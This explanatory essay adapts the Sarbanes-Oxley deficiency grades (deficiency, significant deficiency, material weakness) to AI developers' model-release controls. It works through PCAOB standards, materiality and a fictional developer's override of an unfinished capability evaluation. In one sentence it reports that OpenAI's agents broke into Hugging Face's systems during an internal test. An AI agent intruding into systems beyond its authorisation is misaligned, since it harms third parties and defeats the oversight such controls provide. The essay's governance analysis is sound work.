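# Grading failures in AI safety controls with the Sarbanes-Oxley deficiency scale

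## Controls over model releases and why their failures need grades

The US Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002 after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Act holds managers of publicly traded companies responsible for the internal controls behind their financial statements, and it requires larger companies to have an outside auditor examine those controls. An auditor who finds a fault in a control grades it as a deficiency, a significant deficiency or a material weakness, according to how likely a misstatement in the accounts is and how large it could be. Companies that develop AI models now use controls to decide whether to release a new model, and these controls also fail. No standard-setter appears to have published a comparable scale for grading their failures. The financial scale has been in use for some two decades, which makes it an obvious starting point for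 building one.

### Controls, objectives and deficiencies

A control is an automatic or human step meant to prevent or detect a specified bad outcome. Some controls prevent, such as a company's rule that large payments need a second signature, or an AI developer's deployment software that blocks a model until the evaluation team has marked its tests complete. Others detect, such as a weekly comparison of the models running on the developer's servers with its list of approved models, which finds an unapproved model only after it is running.

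An auditor judges a control against a control objective, the specific target it has to meet. One such objective is that no model is released before its capability evaluation is complete. A capability evaluation is a set of tests of what the model can do, including dangerous things such as helping to make a weapon. Because this objective concerns the review, not the model, the control has failed if a developer releases an untested model, even if the model turns out to be harmless. A careful review may also clear a model that later does harm nobody could have foreseen. That may be a reason to improve the tests, but the developer still met the objective. Release controls therefore exist to prevent dangerous releases, meaning those that a properly conducted review would have stopped or allowed only with further safeguards, which is a narrower category than all harm from AI.

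A deficiency is a control that is missing, is flawed in design, or does not work as designed. Suppose a developer's rules require a capability evaluation of every new model, but count a model as new only if it has a new name. A team retrains an existing model on many biology papers, keeps the name, and releases it without an evaluation. Everyone followed the rules, so this is a deficiency in design. Now suppose the rules require an evaluation of the final version of every model, but the evaluators, short of time, test a version three weeks older than the one released. The rule is sound but people did not follow it, so this is a deficiency in operation.

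An auditor can often find a flaw in a control's design from the written procedure alone, and the flaw will recur with every release of the same kind however diligent the staff are. A failure of operation shows up only in the records of actual releases, and the auditor still has to find out whether it happened once or happens regularly.

### What developers promise to do before a release

The objectives for a release review come mostly from the developer's safety framework. This published policy sets out which capabilities are dangerous, how the developer tests for them and which safeguards they require. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organization that tests models for dangerous capabilities, compares the frameworks of twelve companies. Nine of them set capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose a severe risk without new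 protections. For instance, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold in biology if it can give people with only basic training meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

Developers usually start from such a threshold and evaluate the model against it. Seven of the twelve companies say their evaluations will draw out the model's full abilities, because a weaker test would understate the danger. If the model reaches the threshold, the developer adds safeguards, which all twelve frameworks provide for in some form. Nine also describe conditions under which the company will halt its deployment plans. OpenAI's framework has a further "Critical" level that requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans to release the model. These counts date from December 2025, and at least one company, Anthropic, has since replaced its policy. Frameworks are not purely voluntary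 in California, where Senate Bill 53, as quoted by METR, requires large developers to publish one and comply with it.

None of this is yet a control. METR quotes OpenAI's commitment to hold back a High-capability model until the associated risks are "sufficiently minimized", but an auditor cannot test that wording as written. Someone has to turn it into steps that specify who decides that the risks are small enough, on what evidence, by what date, and where the decision is recorded.

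### What internal audit checks

Checking those steps is the job of internal audit. *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function* (Schuett, 2023) uses the term for a team that evaluates the company's risk management and controls, is independent of senior management and reports directly to the board of directors, typically to its audit committee. This is the stricter corporate sense of a phrase that often means any audit a company carries out on itself. In the Three Lines Model, a common scheme for dividing up responsibility for risk, the first line is the people who build and sell the product, and they are responsible for the risk. The second line is specialists in fields such as compliance or security, who support and challenge the first. Internal audit is the third and last line inside the company. It takes no part in the core operations and gives the board an independent opinion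 on the other two lines.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) separates three kinds of audit that a team at an AI developer could do. Model audits check whether the dangerous-capability tests reflect the model's real behavior. System audits cover what surrounds the model, such as access controls and monitoring. Governance audits cover the company's decision-making, including release gates and the power to override them. The paper rates governance audits as the cheapest and the slowest to go out of date, and model audits as the most direct but quick to age, since new ways of attacking a model keep appearing. A release review involves both governance and model audits. An auditor can tell from the dates on a form whether an executive signed before the launch, but judging the evaluation behind the signature takes someone who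 understands evaluations.

Developers hire outsiders to test particular models and safeguards, and they obtain security certificates, but Gomez and colleagues found little evidence of assurance that companies comply with their own safety frameworks. The pace of releases is also a difficulty, because the same paper puts major ones at roughly one every 110 days. An annual audit would therefore look back on about three releases, some of them months after the public had the model. Schuett adds that internal audit creates friction, that senior management can capture it, and that its value depends on whether the individual auditors can recognize bad practice.

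### A developer with twenty releases a year

Tarnbrook, a fictional company, illustrates the grading problem. It makes 20 releases a year, and each must pass a five-step release review. The count includes updated versions of older models and models that its own staff use extensively. The review steps and all the numbers are invented too.

| Step | What happens | Control objective |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Register the release | The product team enters the model, its changes and its intended users in a register | No model goes out unless it is in the register |
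| 2. Evaluate capabilities | The evaluation team tests the final version against the thresholds in the safety framework | No model goes out before its capability evaluation is complete |
| 3. Test safeguards | A red team, staff who play the attacker, tries to get past the model's protections | No model above a threshold goes out with untested safeguards |
| 4. Independent review | A reviewer from outside the product team checks the evidence against the framework | Someone with no stake in the launch date has examined every file |
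| 5. Executive sign-off | A named executive approves the release in writing | No model goes out without a recorded decision by a person who answers for it |

At the end of the year, Tarnbrook's internal auditors review the files and find eight lapses. A lapse is a single instance in which a control was skipped, late, incomplete or overridden.

Six of the failures are late signatures. Each time, the executive had approved the release in a meeting, as the minutes show, but signed the form a day or two after the model was released.

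For release 9, the red team tested the safeguards only in English, although the test plan lists six languages. The model was above the company's threshold for help with cyberattacks. The team ran the remaining tests a week after the release and found the safeguards noticeably weaker in one language.

In release 17, a product lead used an override meant for urgent security fixes to mark the capability evaluation complete while it was still running. The reviewer and the executive went ahead with the release based on interim results. The previous version of the model had scored just below the threshold for help with biological weapons. The evaluation finished nineteen days after the release, and the new version also scored below the threshold.

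Most people would rank the override as the most serious failure and the late signatures as the least, but it is harder to give reasons that would lead another auditor to the same order. Ranking by frequency would put the late signatures first, since they occurred in 30 percent of releases, while the override and the English-only safeguard test each occurred in 5 percent. The failures can't be ranked by actual harm because none of the eight caused any. The override is the most serious because it could have allowed the release of a model able to help with biological weapons, and because later steps relied on the false entry. Two sensible auditors could well disagree about the English-only test. The model was known to be dangerous in the wrong hands and the gap in testing was real, but it was partial and the team closed it within weeks at most.

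The auditor must also infer deficiencies from the lapses in the files, because the grades apply to deficiencies. The six late signatures probably point to one deficiency in operation, a habit of doing the paperwork afterwards. The override was a single lapse, but it revealed a deficiency in design, because a product lead could use the override alone and for any reason. That deficiency was present in all 20 of the year's releases, although someone used the override in only one.

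### Why a list or a single verdict falls short

Tarnbrook's auditors could give the board a list of the year's eight lapses. Twenty releases with five steps each make 100 steps, so the compliance rate would be 92 percent. If the entries were in date order, the override would appear near the end. Suppose that next year the executive signs every form on time, the red team again leaves out some languages once, and product leads use the override three times. The list would shrink to four entries and compliance would rise to 96 percent, even though use of the override, the most dangerous practice, had tripled.

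A single pass-or-fail verdict does no better. If any lapse means failure, hardly anyone passes. A developer that performs 100 steps a year, each correctly 98 percent of the time, has about a 13 percent chance (0.98 to the power of 100) of a year without a lapse, assuming for simplicity that the slips are independent. It would fail in roughly seven years out of eight, and the board would soon stop paying attention to the verdict. The strict rule also gives staff a reason to argue lapses away or leave them out of the record, because a late form fails the developer just as an override does. A gentler rule, such as a pass for 90 percent compliance, would clear Tarnbrook in the year of the override, and the finding would disappear.

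Grades can solve this problem if they reflect the possible consequence of a failure and its likelihood, rather than the number of failures. The auditors can then report the late signatures without causing alarm and still bring the override to the board the same week.

### Where Sarbanes-Oxley stops

Sarbanes-Oxley requires companies to assess only their controls over financial reporting. In law, a material weakness is a deficiency, or a combination of them, that leaves a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the accounts will go uncaught. Tarnbrook's override is therefore not in itself a material weakness, however dangerous the model might have been. A safety failure can still affect the accounts indirectly. If a model injures people and they sue, the company may have to estimate and disclose the loss, and if nobody told the accountants about the incident, that would be a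 failure of financial control. But the auditor would then be grading the failure to inform the accountants, not the decision to release the model. An Illinois audit law and the voluntary White House accord of September 2026 come closer to addressing safety controls themselves.

Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and NVIDIA have been on both sides of this boundary for years. All four have publicly traded shares and appear in METR's comparison. Anthropic has now joined them, and its models are nearly its whole business. Anthropic (2026) announced on 26 October 2026 that it had filed a Form S-1, the registration statement that precedes a public offering in the United States. Its shares began trading on the Nasdaq on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026). OpenAI filed confidentially in June (Los Angeles Times,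 *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing*, 2026) and reportedly expects to list in 2027 (Asianet Newsable, *Anthropic Closes Up 17% While Nasdaq Falls*).

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) leaves the "emerging growth company" box on its cover unchecked. That status lets newly public companies with annual revenue below about $1.2 billion postpone an outside auditor's examination of their controls, and Anthropic's 2025 revenue was nearly four times that limit. Anthropic still has some time, because long-standing rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission, the US markets regulator, let new registrants wait until their second annual report to include management's first report on financial controls. If Anthropic discloses a material weakness, in the registration statement or later, the term will refer to its accounts, so readers could not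 use the presence or absence of one to judge how the company reviews its models.

Even so, the Sarbanes-Oxley terms will probably be applied to release controls too. Nasdaq companies must have an audit committee, even a "controlled company" such as Anthropic, whose founders will hold just over half of the votes on most shareholder matters. If internal audit reports to that committee, as Schuett describes, the same directors will hear about faults in the accounts and in the release review, possibly in the same meeting. They have reason to ask about the release review, because the risks in the filing include new models arriving too quickly for the company to evaluate and safeguard them, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. In a message on the first day of trading, chief executive Dario Amodei promised to pace training and deployment, "taking as long as is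 necessary to have confidence that they are safe", as Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports. A committee that wants to know whether the company is keeping that promise will need findings about the release review, ranked by seriousness.

Using the legal terms from Sarbanes-Oxley to grade failures in release controls would be a mistake. If a company's minutes record "a material weakness in the release review", shareholders and their lawyers may look for an error in the accounts. A scale for safety controls can avoid this by calling its grades lowest, middle and top.

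## How the Sarbanes-Oxley scale grades a deficiency

Defining those three grades requires knowing how auditors tell the financial ones apart. The rules come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), the regulator that Sarbanes-Oxley created to oversee the auditors of US public companies. Its standard on auditing financial controls, *AS 2201* (2007), covers grading in paragraphs .62 to .70 and defines the grades in an appendix. None of these passages contains a numerical threshold, and amendments that take effect on 15 December 2026 leave them unchanged.

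### The three definitions

In the PCAOB's definition of a deficiency, a control should prevent or detect misstatements, which are accidental or deliberate errors or omissions in the accounts. A well-designed control also has a deficiency in operation if the person performing it lacks the authority or competence to do so. If a junior clerk approves a valuation of complex derivatives that he cannot follow, the control has failed even though he signed the form. A release review fails in the same way if its independent reviewer has no power to stop a launch.

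A deficiency is a material weakness if it creates a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement in the annual or interim accounts will go uncaught. If a company has even one material weakness, nobody may call its financial controls effective.

A significant deficiency is less severe than a material weakness but still deserves the attention of the people who oversee the company's financial reporting, usually the audit committee. This definition sets no threshold for likelihood or size, so auditors have stated criteria only for distinguishing a significant deficiency from a material weakness. To distinguish it from a lesser deficiency, they judge whether the committee should hear about the problem.

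The upper boundary also limits what auditors must search for. They must evaluate every deficiency they find, but they have to search only for those that could, alone or together, amount to a material weakness. They also grade as of a single date, normally the end of the financial year. A company that repairs a faulty control in September, and can show that it has worked since, may finish the year without a material weakness. Grading as of a single date suits annual accounts, because the company can still correct them before publishing them. It would suit a release review less well. If Tarnbrook had restricted its override in December, release 17 would still have gone out before its evaluation was complete.

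### What could happen, whether or not it did

The severity of a deficiency depends on how likely the controls are to miss a misstatement and how large that misstatement could be. Auditors consider the two together rather than scoring each and multiplying the scores, because a material weakness is defined by the likelihood of a material misstatement. AS 2201 notes that a small misstatement is often more likely than a large one. For example, if employees of a large company claim taxi fares without receipts, small errors are almost certain. But taxi fares could hardly distort the accounts enough to matter to investors, so the deficiency is not a material weakness, however often the errors occur.

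The severity of a deficiency does not depend on whether a misstatement has actually occurred. If a treasurer can both create and approve payments, the deficiency is just as severe whether or not he has stolen anything. Likewise, Tarnbrook's override would be graded just as severely even though the new version of the model turned out to score below the threshold. The PCAOB also warns auditors not to conclude that a control works just because they found no misstatements. They have to test the control itself.

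### Likelihood and the meaning of "reasonable possibility"

The PCAOB took its likelihood threshold from Statement No. 5 (FAS 5), issued in 1975 by the Financial Accounting Standards Board (FASB), which writes US accounting rules. FAS 5 covers losses that may or may not occur, such as the cost of a pending lawsuit. The PCAOB's *AU Section 337B* (1975) reprints excerpts from it that define an event as "probable" if it is likely to occur, "remote" if the chance of it is slight, and "reasonably possible" if the chance is more than remote but less than likely.

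If a loss is probable and the company can reasonably estimate the amount, it must record the loss in its accounts straight away. If the loss is only reasonably possible, the company must describe it in the notes. In one of the rule's examples, a company in a tax dispute will probably have to pay $2 million on one issue, and a court might order it to pay $8 million more on another. The company records the $2 million, and discloses the $8 million if that loss is reasonably possible.

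When an auditor grades a deficiency, an event is a "reasonable possibility" if its likelihood is either "reasonably possible" or "probable", so the threshold is just above "remote". FAS 5 requires a company to disclose a possible loss at the same threshold, but to record the loss in its accounts only at a much higher one.

Nobody has attached a percentage to that point. FAS 5 is now in section 450-20 of the FASB's codified standards, and Deloitte's *History of Guidance on Contingencies* notes that the glossary there still gives no quantitative thresholds for the three terms. The PCAOB adds that an auditor can decide whether a possibility is reasonable without estimating a probability. Two auditors can therefore disagree about whether a one-in-twenty chance is slight without either breaking a rule. The terms also fit lawsuits better than controls, because a lawsuit is a known dispute and a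 lawyer can give an opinion on the odds. An auditor grading a control has to imagine errors that may not have happened yet.

In place of a number, auditors get a list of risk factors, which the PCAOB describes as incomplete:

- The nature of the accounts involved. Dealings with companies that an executive owns are riskier than ordinary sales.
- How easily someone could lose or steal the asset. Cash is more exposed than a warehouse.
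- How much judgment the amount requires. An estimate of unpaid customer debts that will never be collected leaves more room for error than a fixed rent.
- How the control relates to other controls, which may depend on it or duplicate it.
- How the deficiencies interact, since several that affect the same account may together amount to a material weakness.
- What the deficiency could lead to in future.

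Most of these factors describe how exposed the company is when the control fails, rather than how often it has failed. A control with a single lapse can therefore leave a higher likelihood of misstatement than one with a dozen.

### Magnitude and what counts as material

To judge magnitude, the auditor starts with the amounts that pass through the faulty control, both the sums in the accounts and the volume of transactions in the current period or expected in future ones. A company can overstate an account by no more than the amount it recorded. If it records $40 million of customer debts and none of them exist, the overstatement is $40 million. Understatement has no such limit, because the books don't show the size of unrecorded debts.

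The auditor then compares the possible misstatement with the measure of materiality used in the audit of the annual accounts. *Staff Accounting Bulletin No. 99* (1999), from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), is the standard guidance on materiality. Under the bulletin, a matter is material when there is a "substantial likelihood" that a reasonable person would think it important. Under the US Supreme Court's version, a fact is material if a reasonable investor would have seen it as significantly altering the "total mix" of available information.

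The bulletin opens with a company whose errors add up to a 4 percent overstatement of net income. Management and the auditor accept the errors because no item is wrong by more than 5 percent, a common rule of thumb. The SEC's staff allowed the 5 percent rule as a first step but found no basis in law or in the accounting literature for relying on it alone. The bulletin is the staff's interpretation and lacks the force of an SEC rule.

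For a company with a profit of $100 million, the rule of thumb gives a starting figure of $5 million, but a much smaller misstatement can still be material. The bulletin's examples include a misstatement that turns a loss into a profit, masks a change in the earnings trend, or hides that the company missed analysts' forecasts. A small misstatement can also be material if it involves an important part of the business, helps the company appear to comply with a regulation or the terms of a loan, raises the managers' bonuses, or conceals an illegal transaction. The auditor should also ask whether the company could have measured the item precisely or had to estimate it.

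Intent counts as evidence that a misstatement is material, because managers who deliberately misstate a small amount to improve reported earnings presumably believe that investors will care about it. The SEC said it issued the bulletin because more companies had been using supposedly immaterial adjustments to manage their earnings. Thomson Reuters' *No Need to Change SEC Guidance on Materiality* (2024) reports that experts saw no need to change the guidance at its 25th anniversary, though they thought people might need better training in applying it.

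Materiality thus depends on a figure that anyone can calculate and a judgment that can override it. The judgment mostly serves to make small amounts material, since the bulletin lists qualitative reasons for treating a small amount that way but has no matching list of reasons to dismiss a large one.

### Indicators and the prudent official

Before settling on a grade, the auditor considers whether another control would catch what the faulty one misses, provided it is precise enough to stop a material misstatement. The auditor also looks for four indicators of a material weakness:

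- Senior managers have committed fraud, whether or not the amount was material.
- The company has restated earlier accounts to correct a material misstatement.
- The auditor has found a material misstatement in the current period, in circumstances suggesting that the company's own controls would have missed it.
- The audit committee does not oversee financial reporting and its controls effectively.

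Two of these concern misstatements that have already happened. Severity does not depend on whether one has happened, but a misstatement that the controls missed does show that such a failure was possible. A year without one shows much less, since the company may have been lucky. The fraud indicator applies whatever the amount, presumably because a dishonest executive can order staff to ignore almost any control.

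The release that adopted the PCAOB's *Auditing Standard No. 5* (2007) explains that auditors should not use the list of indicators as a checklist. A company may or may not have a material weakness, whether or not it shows any of the indicators.

The last step is the "prudent officials" test. The auditor asks what level of detail and degree of assurance would satisfy prudent officials, managing their own affairs, that the company records its transactions well enough to prepare proper accounts. If the deficiency might prevent them from being satisfied, the auditor treats it as a further indicator of a material weakness. The SEC bulletin traces the phrase to the Securities Exchange Act, where it sets the standard of care for a company's books. That standard is separate from materiality, so a company can break the law by keeping careless records of immaterial sums.

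The test's obvious weakness is that the prudent official is imaginary, so an auditor who already thinks the deficiency is minor will probably imagine an official who agrees. The test is still a useful check on arithmetic, because an auditor who has calculated an exposure just under the materiality figure must also ask whether a careful person would accept the control in their own business. It can only make the grade more severe, since the standard does not let an auditor downgrade a material weakness on the grounds that a prudent official would accept it.

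### Why the PCAOB rewrote its 2004 definitions

AS 2201 is the second version of the scale. The first, Auditing Standard No. 2 (AS 2), appeared in March 2004 and used the same three grades with different definitions.

| Grade | AS 2 (2004) | AS 2201 (2007) |
|---|---|---|
| Material weakness | More than a remote likelihood of a material misstatement | A reasonable possibility of a material misstatement |
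| Significant deficiency | More than a remote likelihood of a misstatement that is more than inconsequential | Less severe than a material weakness, but important enough to merit the attention of those who oversee financial reporting |

The old scale was simpler than the new one. It had one likelihood threshold and two size thresholds, so an auditor could in principle grade any deficiency by answering two questions, one about likelihood and one about size. But the audits cost more than expected, and the PCAOB (2005) found that they were often less effective and efficient than it had intended. The wording of the definitions contributed to these problems.

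Under FAS 5, "more than remote" means "reasonably possible or probable", but some companies and auditors took it to mean a much lower likelihood. According to the business publication CFO, Tom Ray, who worked on the standard for the PCAOB, said in 2006 that the phrase led auditors to concentrate on minor details, and thought "reasonable possibility" might help. The board adopted that wording while acknowledging that both phrases describe the same threshold. Commenters on the draft disagreed about whether the change would save any work.

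The middle grade, significant deficiency, caused a different problem. AS 2 defined a material weakness as a kind of significant deficiency, and the law firm Cooley recorded the concern that this led auditors to work in enough detail to find every significant deficiency. The PCAOB's 2006 draft kept a two-part test but replaced "more than inconsequential" with "significant". At least one commenter wanted to drop the middle grade. The board kept it because it thought audit committees should hear about important problems below the top grade, but it removed the thresholds and moved the auditor's related duties to the part of the standard on communication.

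A board member defended the new wording in the PCAOB's *Statement on Adoption of Auditing Standard No. 5 and Related Proposals*, arguing that AS 2 had made auditors apply "abstract phrases" to deficiencies. "Important enough to merit attention" is hardly less abstract, but an experienced auditor can at least judge directly whether a deficiency meets that description, whereas "more than inconsequential" led auditors to look for a number.

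The same statement expressed the hope that material weaknesses would now serve as an early warning. Some commenters had told the board that auditors often identified a material weakness only after finding a material misstatement. Both versions of the standard define a material weakness by what could go wrong, so those auditors were not applying the definition as written. A misstatement is easy to point to and hard for a company to dispute, while an auditor who reports a material weakness without one has to defend a prediction. Anyone grading AI release controls should expect the same temptation to wait for an incident, which would come only after the release.

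The SEC (2007) approved the new standard that July. The PCAOB first numbered it AS 5 and later renumbered it AS 2201.

### One missing approval in twenty-five

Neither standard shows an auditor how to get from a failed test to a grade. To provide a method, nine firms, including Deloitte, Ernst & Young, KPMG and PricewaterhouseCoopers, wrote *A Framework for Evaluating Process/Transaction-Level Exceptions and Deficiencies* (2004) with the accounting professor William Messier. The third and final version, finished by January 2005, also covered combinations of deficiencies, according to Governance Focus' *Auditors Issue Joint Framework for Evaluating Internal Control Deficiencies* (2005). The framework is better known as *A Framework for Evaluating Control Exceptions and Deficiencies*, the title used in *GAIT for IT General Control Deficiency Assessment* (2022). The PCAOB did not endorse it,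 as IAS Plus' *Framework for evaluating internal control deficiencies* (2004) notes, and the firms cautioned against applying it mechanically.

This example applies the first version's method to invented figures. A wholesaler pays its suppliers $40 million a year, and a manager must approve each invoice before payment. The auditor has set materiality at $5 million. She tests 25 invoices, expecting all of them to be approved, and finds one without an approval.

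She first has to decide whether this exception amounts to a deficiency. One in 25 is 4 percent, but a sample that small could easily understate the true rate. The framework therefore uses the "upper limit deviation rate", a cautious estimate that the true rate is unlikely to exceed. At 90 percent confidence, it is the failure rate *p* at which a sample of 25 would contain no more than one exception only 10 percent of the time:

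(1 − *p*)²⁵ + 25*p*(1 − *p*)²⁴ = 0.10, which gives *p* ≈ 14.7 percent.

The firms' benchmark for frequently performed manual controls is 90 percent confidence that the exception rate is no higher than 10 percent. A sample of 25 with no exceptions would have met it, with an upper limit of 8.8 percent, but a single exception in that sample is enough to fail.

If the auditor has reason to think the exception was a fluke, she may extend the test. Another 25 invoices without an exception would bring the upper limit down to about 7.6 percent, and she could then treat the missing approval as negligible. But in this case she learns that the manager was on holiday and had no deputy. Managers take holidays every year, so more testing would not help, and she records a deficiency.

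Next she estimates its size. The "gross exposure" is the worst case, all $40 million that passes through the control. Multiplying it by the upper limit gives the "adjusted exposure":

$40 million × 14.7 percent ≈ $5.9 million.

She first compares the adjusted exposure with $1 million, which is 20 percent of materiality. The framework presumes that a misstatement of at least that size is more than inconsequential. The exposure is well above it, and no other control covers the same risk, so under AS 2 the deficiency is at least significant. The exposure is also above the $5 million materiality threshold, so its size does not rule out the top grade.

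Under the framework, she can still conclude that a material misstatement is only a remote possibility. The exposure reaches $5.9 million only if the control fails at the highest plausible rate and every unapproved invoice is wrong in its full amount. At the 4 percent failure rate she observed, the exposure would be $1.6 million. Even at 14.7 percent, about 85 percent of the money paid on unapproved invoices would have to be wrong for the misstatement to reach $5 million. If most invoices are routine bills for the same goods each month, she may well judge that much error a remote possibility and settle on a significant deficiency. But if the employee who enters invoices can also add new suppliers to the system, he could invent a supplier and pay himself, and a material weakness would be much harder to rule out. In both cases, her last step is to ask what a prudent official would conclude.

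So the calculation shows the auditor which assumptions she would have to defend to give a lower grade, but it does not determine the grade. The $1 million line also no longer has an official basis, because it is an interpretation of "more than inconsequential", a phrase the PCAOB dropped in 2007. The comparison with materiality is still a reasonable aid under the current standard.

| Part of the evaluation | In the example | Needs a money amount? |
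|---|---|---|
| Exceptions in the sample | 1 in 25 | No |
| Cause of the exception | No deputy for the manager | No |
| Upper limit deviation rate | 14.7% | No |
| Gross exposure | $40 million | Yes |
| Adjusted exposure | $5.9 million | Yes |
| Line for "more than inconsequential" | $1 million | Yes |
| Materiality | $5 million | Yes |
| Whether a material misstatement is only a remote possibility | The auditor's judgment | Yes, because "material" starts from an amount |
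| Prudent officials test | The auditor's judgment | No |

The central steps are possible because the exposure and the limit are both amounts of money. The auditor can add up thousands of unlike invoices, take a percentage of the total and compare the result with the limit she set before the test. Multiplying by a failure rate also makes sense if the invoices are of similar size, because a control that fails on a seventh of them puts roughly a seventh of the money at risk.

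The rate applies only to deficiencies in operation. If the wholesaler had no approval step, the auditor would have nothing to sample and would start from the full $40 million. Tarnbrook's override is also a deficiency in design, so the same applies to it.

An auditor could still calculate a failure rate for release controls such as the executive's signature, though 20 releases a year is a small sample. The rate would count every release equally, even though one may be a trivial update and the next a model that can help with biological weapons. Tarnbrook's books contain no figure that measures both on the same scale, and no equivalent of the $5 million threshold to compare such a figure with.

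## Magnitude when the consequence is a dangerous release

The wholesaler's auditor knew which bad outcome she was guarding against and could measure it in dollars. An auditor of release controls first has to decide what the bad outcome is. It could be the developer publishing a materially false claim about a model's safety, a dangerous release, or the harm a model does after release. Tarnbrook's lapses get quite different grades depending on which outcome the auditor chooses.

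### A false claim, a dangerous release or the harm itself

An AI developer's closest equivalent to a set of accounts is the system card, a public document that describes a new model's capabilities, the tests the developer ran and the risks that remain. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) likewise treats system cards as the analogue of financial statements, and safety and security measures as the internal controls whose effectiveness an auditor should assess. A material misstatement would then correspond to a false claim in a system card that is serious enough to matter to someone relying on it.

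An auditor can check such a claim against the test records, and Illinois law will soon cover such claims too. The state's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Developers of the largest models will have to publish a transparency report, which can be a system card, by the time they deploy a new or substantially modified model. Large developers must include a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. The Act also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith.

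Suppose Tarnbrook publishes a system card with each public release, and its staff copy the test results from the release register. The card for release 17 therefore lists the capability evaluation as complete and the model as below the threshold for biological weapons. The evaluation was still running, so the card was false, and the override deserves the top grade because it led to a false statement about such an important claim. If Tarnbrook's cards always disclosed which tests were unfinished, the override could not lead to a false claim and would drop to the lowest grade, although the public would receive the same model. The grade for the English-only safeguard test would also depend on whether the card mentioned the missing languages.

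This would be the right result in accounting, where controls exist to make reporting accurate. A company that accurately reports a ruinous loss has good financial controls. But a release review exists to keep dangerous models from going out, and truthfully announcing that a model is untested does not make it safer. Grading by false claims would also reward developers for disclosing less, since a card with fewer claims has fewer that can be false. A model used only by the company's own staff may have no card, and so no claims to grade.

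Grading by harm avoids these problems and measures what people ultimately care about. But if the auditor counts only harm that has happened, all eight of Tarnbrook's lapses get the lowest grade, and the override keeps that grade until somebody builds a weapon. The PCAOB rejected this approach for accounts. If the auditor counts harm that could happen, she has to forecast who would misuse the model, whether they have the laboratory skills to act on its advice, and whether the police would catch them. Two auditors with different views on terrorism would grade the override differently, even if they agreed about everything that happened at Tarnbrook.

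A dangerous release comes between the failed control and the harm, much as a misstatement comes between a failed financial control and an investor's loss. A financial auditor asks whether the accounts could be materially wrong, because the company's controls are supposed to prevent that. She doesn't estimate how much investors would lose by trusting false accounts. An auditor of release controls can likewise ask whether a dangerous release could get through, without estimating the harm it would cause.

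On this test, the late signatures get the lowest grade and the override gets the highest, as most people would expect. The English-only testing is more serious than it first looked. A proper review would have found the weaker language before launch and presumably required a fix. Release 9 was therefore probably a dangerous release, the only one known among the eight lapses, even though nobody came to harm.

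| Lapse at Tarnbrook | Graded by false claims | Graded by dangerous releases | Graded by harm so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six late signatures | Lowest | Lowest | Lowest |
| Safeguards tested only in English | Lowest to top, depending on the card | Middle or top | Lowest |
| Capability evaluation overridden | Lowest to top, depending on the card | Top | Lowest |

The dangerous release is the best of the three candidates, but it has two weaknesses. The auditor has to judge what a proper review would have decided, and people who wanted the launch will argue that such a review would have approved the model. The more serious weakness is that the review's decision depends on the developer's safety framework. If a company sets its thresholds so high that no model reaches them, even a flawless review would approve every model, and no release would count as dangerous. The auditor therefore needs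 a measure of danger from outside the company.

False system cards still matter, so Tarnbrook could add a control objective requiring someone to check each card against the test records before it is published. Its auditors would grade failures of that control separately, and they would not excuse a dangerous release because its card was truthful.

### No recorded amount, no refund and no recall

Once the auditor has decided on the outcome, she has to estimate how bad it could be. The wholesaler could not overstate its payments by more than the $40 million it had recorded. Tarnbrook records figures about a release, such as its customers, revenue and computing costs, but none of them sets an upper limit on the damage. A model that earned $200,000 in its first month could still help one customer do a billion dollars of harm. A release is more like a debt missing from the books, for which financial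 auditors also have no recorded amount to use as an upper limit.

The harm also falls mostly on outsiders. Materiality in finance depends on what would matter to a reasonable investor, who chose to buy the shares and can sell them. The people a biological weapon would harm did not choose to take on that risk, and many may never have heard of the company. An auditor who measured magnitude by Tarnbrook's own possible losses would leave out most of the harm, because bankruptcy limits the company's losses without limiting the damage to other people.

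A company can correct false accounts by restating them, although some investors will already have lost money. Correcting a release is harder. According to Schuett, the main governance problems of advanced AI include that developers can't easily prevent a deployed model from causing harm, and that models can spread quickly. If a model runs only on the developer's servers, the developer can at least switch it off. But some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs, and anyone with a copy can run the model. Brundage and colleagues point out that a thief who steals the weights can use the model without the protections around the public product. So can someone who downloads published weights, and the developer can't get the copies back.

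If Tarnbrook's late evaluation of release 17 had gone badly, the company could have withdrawn the model at once, limiting public access to less than three weeks. The exposure would have been permanent if Tarnbrook had published the weights.

Limits on access come closest to capping the magnitude of a dangerous release. A release to forty vetted hospitals creates less exposure than a release to anyone who can pay, and even extensive use inside the company may expose outsiders less still. Internal use does not reduce the magnitude to zero, however. During an internal test in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes three stages in a model's life: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to outsiders. The company now requires a safety review before a model moves from one stage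 to the next. An auditor could use the same stages to record how many people a deficiency might expose, but would still need to know what the model can do.

### How auditors grade their own firms

Auditors already grade one kind of failure without measuring it in money. Audit firms have to assess their controls over the quality of their own work, such as a rule that only qualified partners sign opinions. If an unqualified partner signs one, the firm's own accounts are still correct and any harm falls on the client's investors, which puts the firm in a position close to Tarnbrook's.

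International Standard on Quality Management 1 (ISQM 1) required firms to have such controls in place by 15 December 2022. Under ISQM 1, a firm judges how severe and how pervasive a deficiency is by investigating its cause and its effect on the whole system of controls. At least once a year, the firm's leaders reach one of three conclusions: the system provides reasonable assurance that the firm is meeting its quality objectives, it does so except for deficiencies with severe but not pervasive effects, or it does not provide that assurance.

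The PCAOB's counterpart, QC 1000, is due to take effect on 15 December 2026. Its most serious grade, the "major QC deficiency", is an unrepaired deficiency, or combination of them, that severely reduces the firm's chances of meeting its quality objectives.

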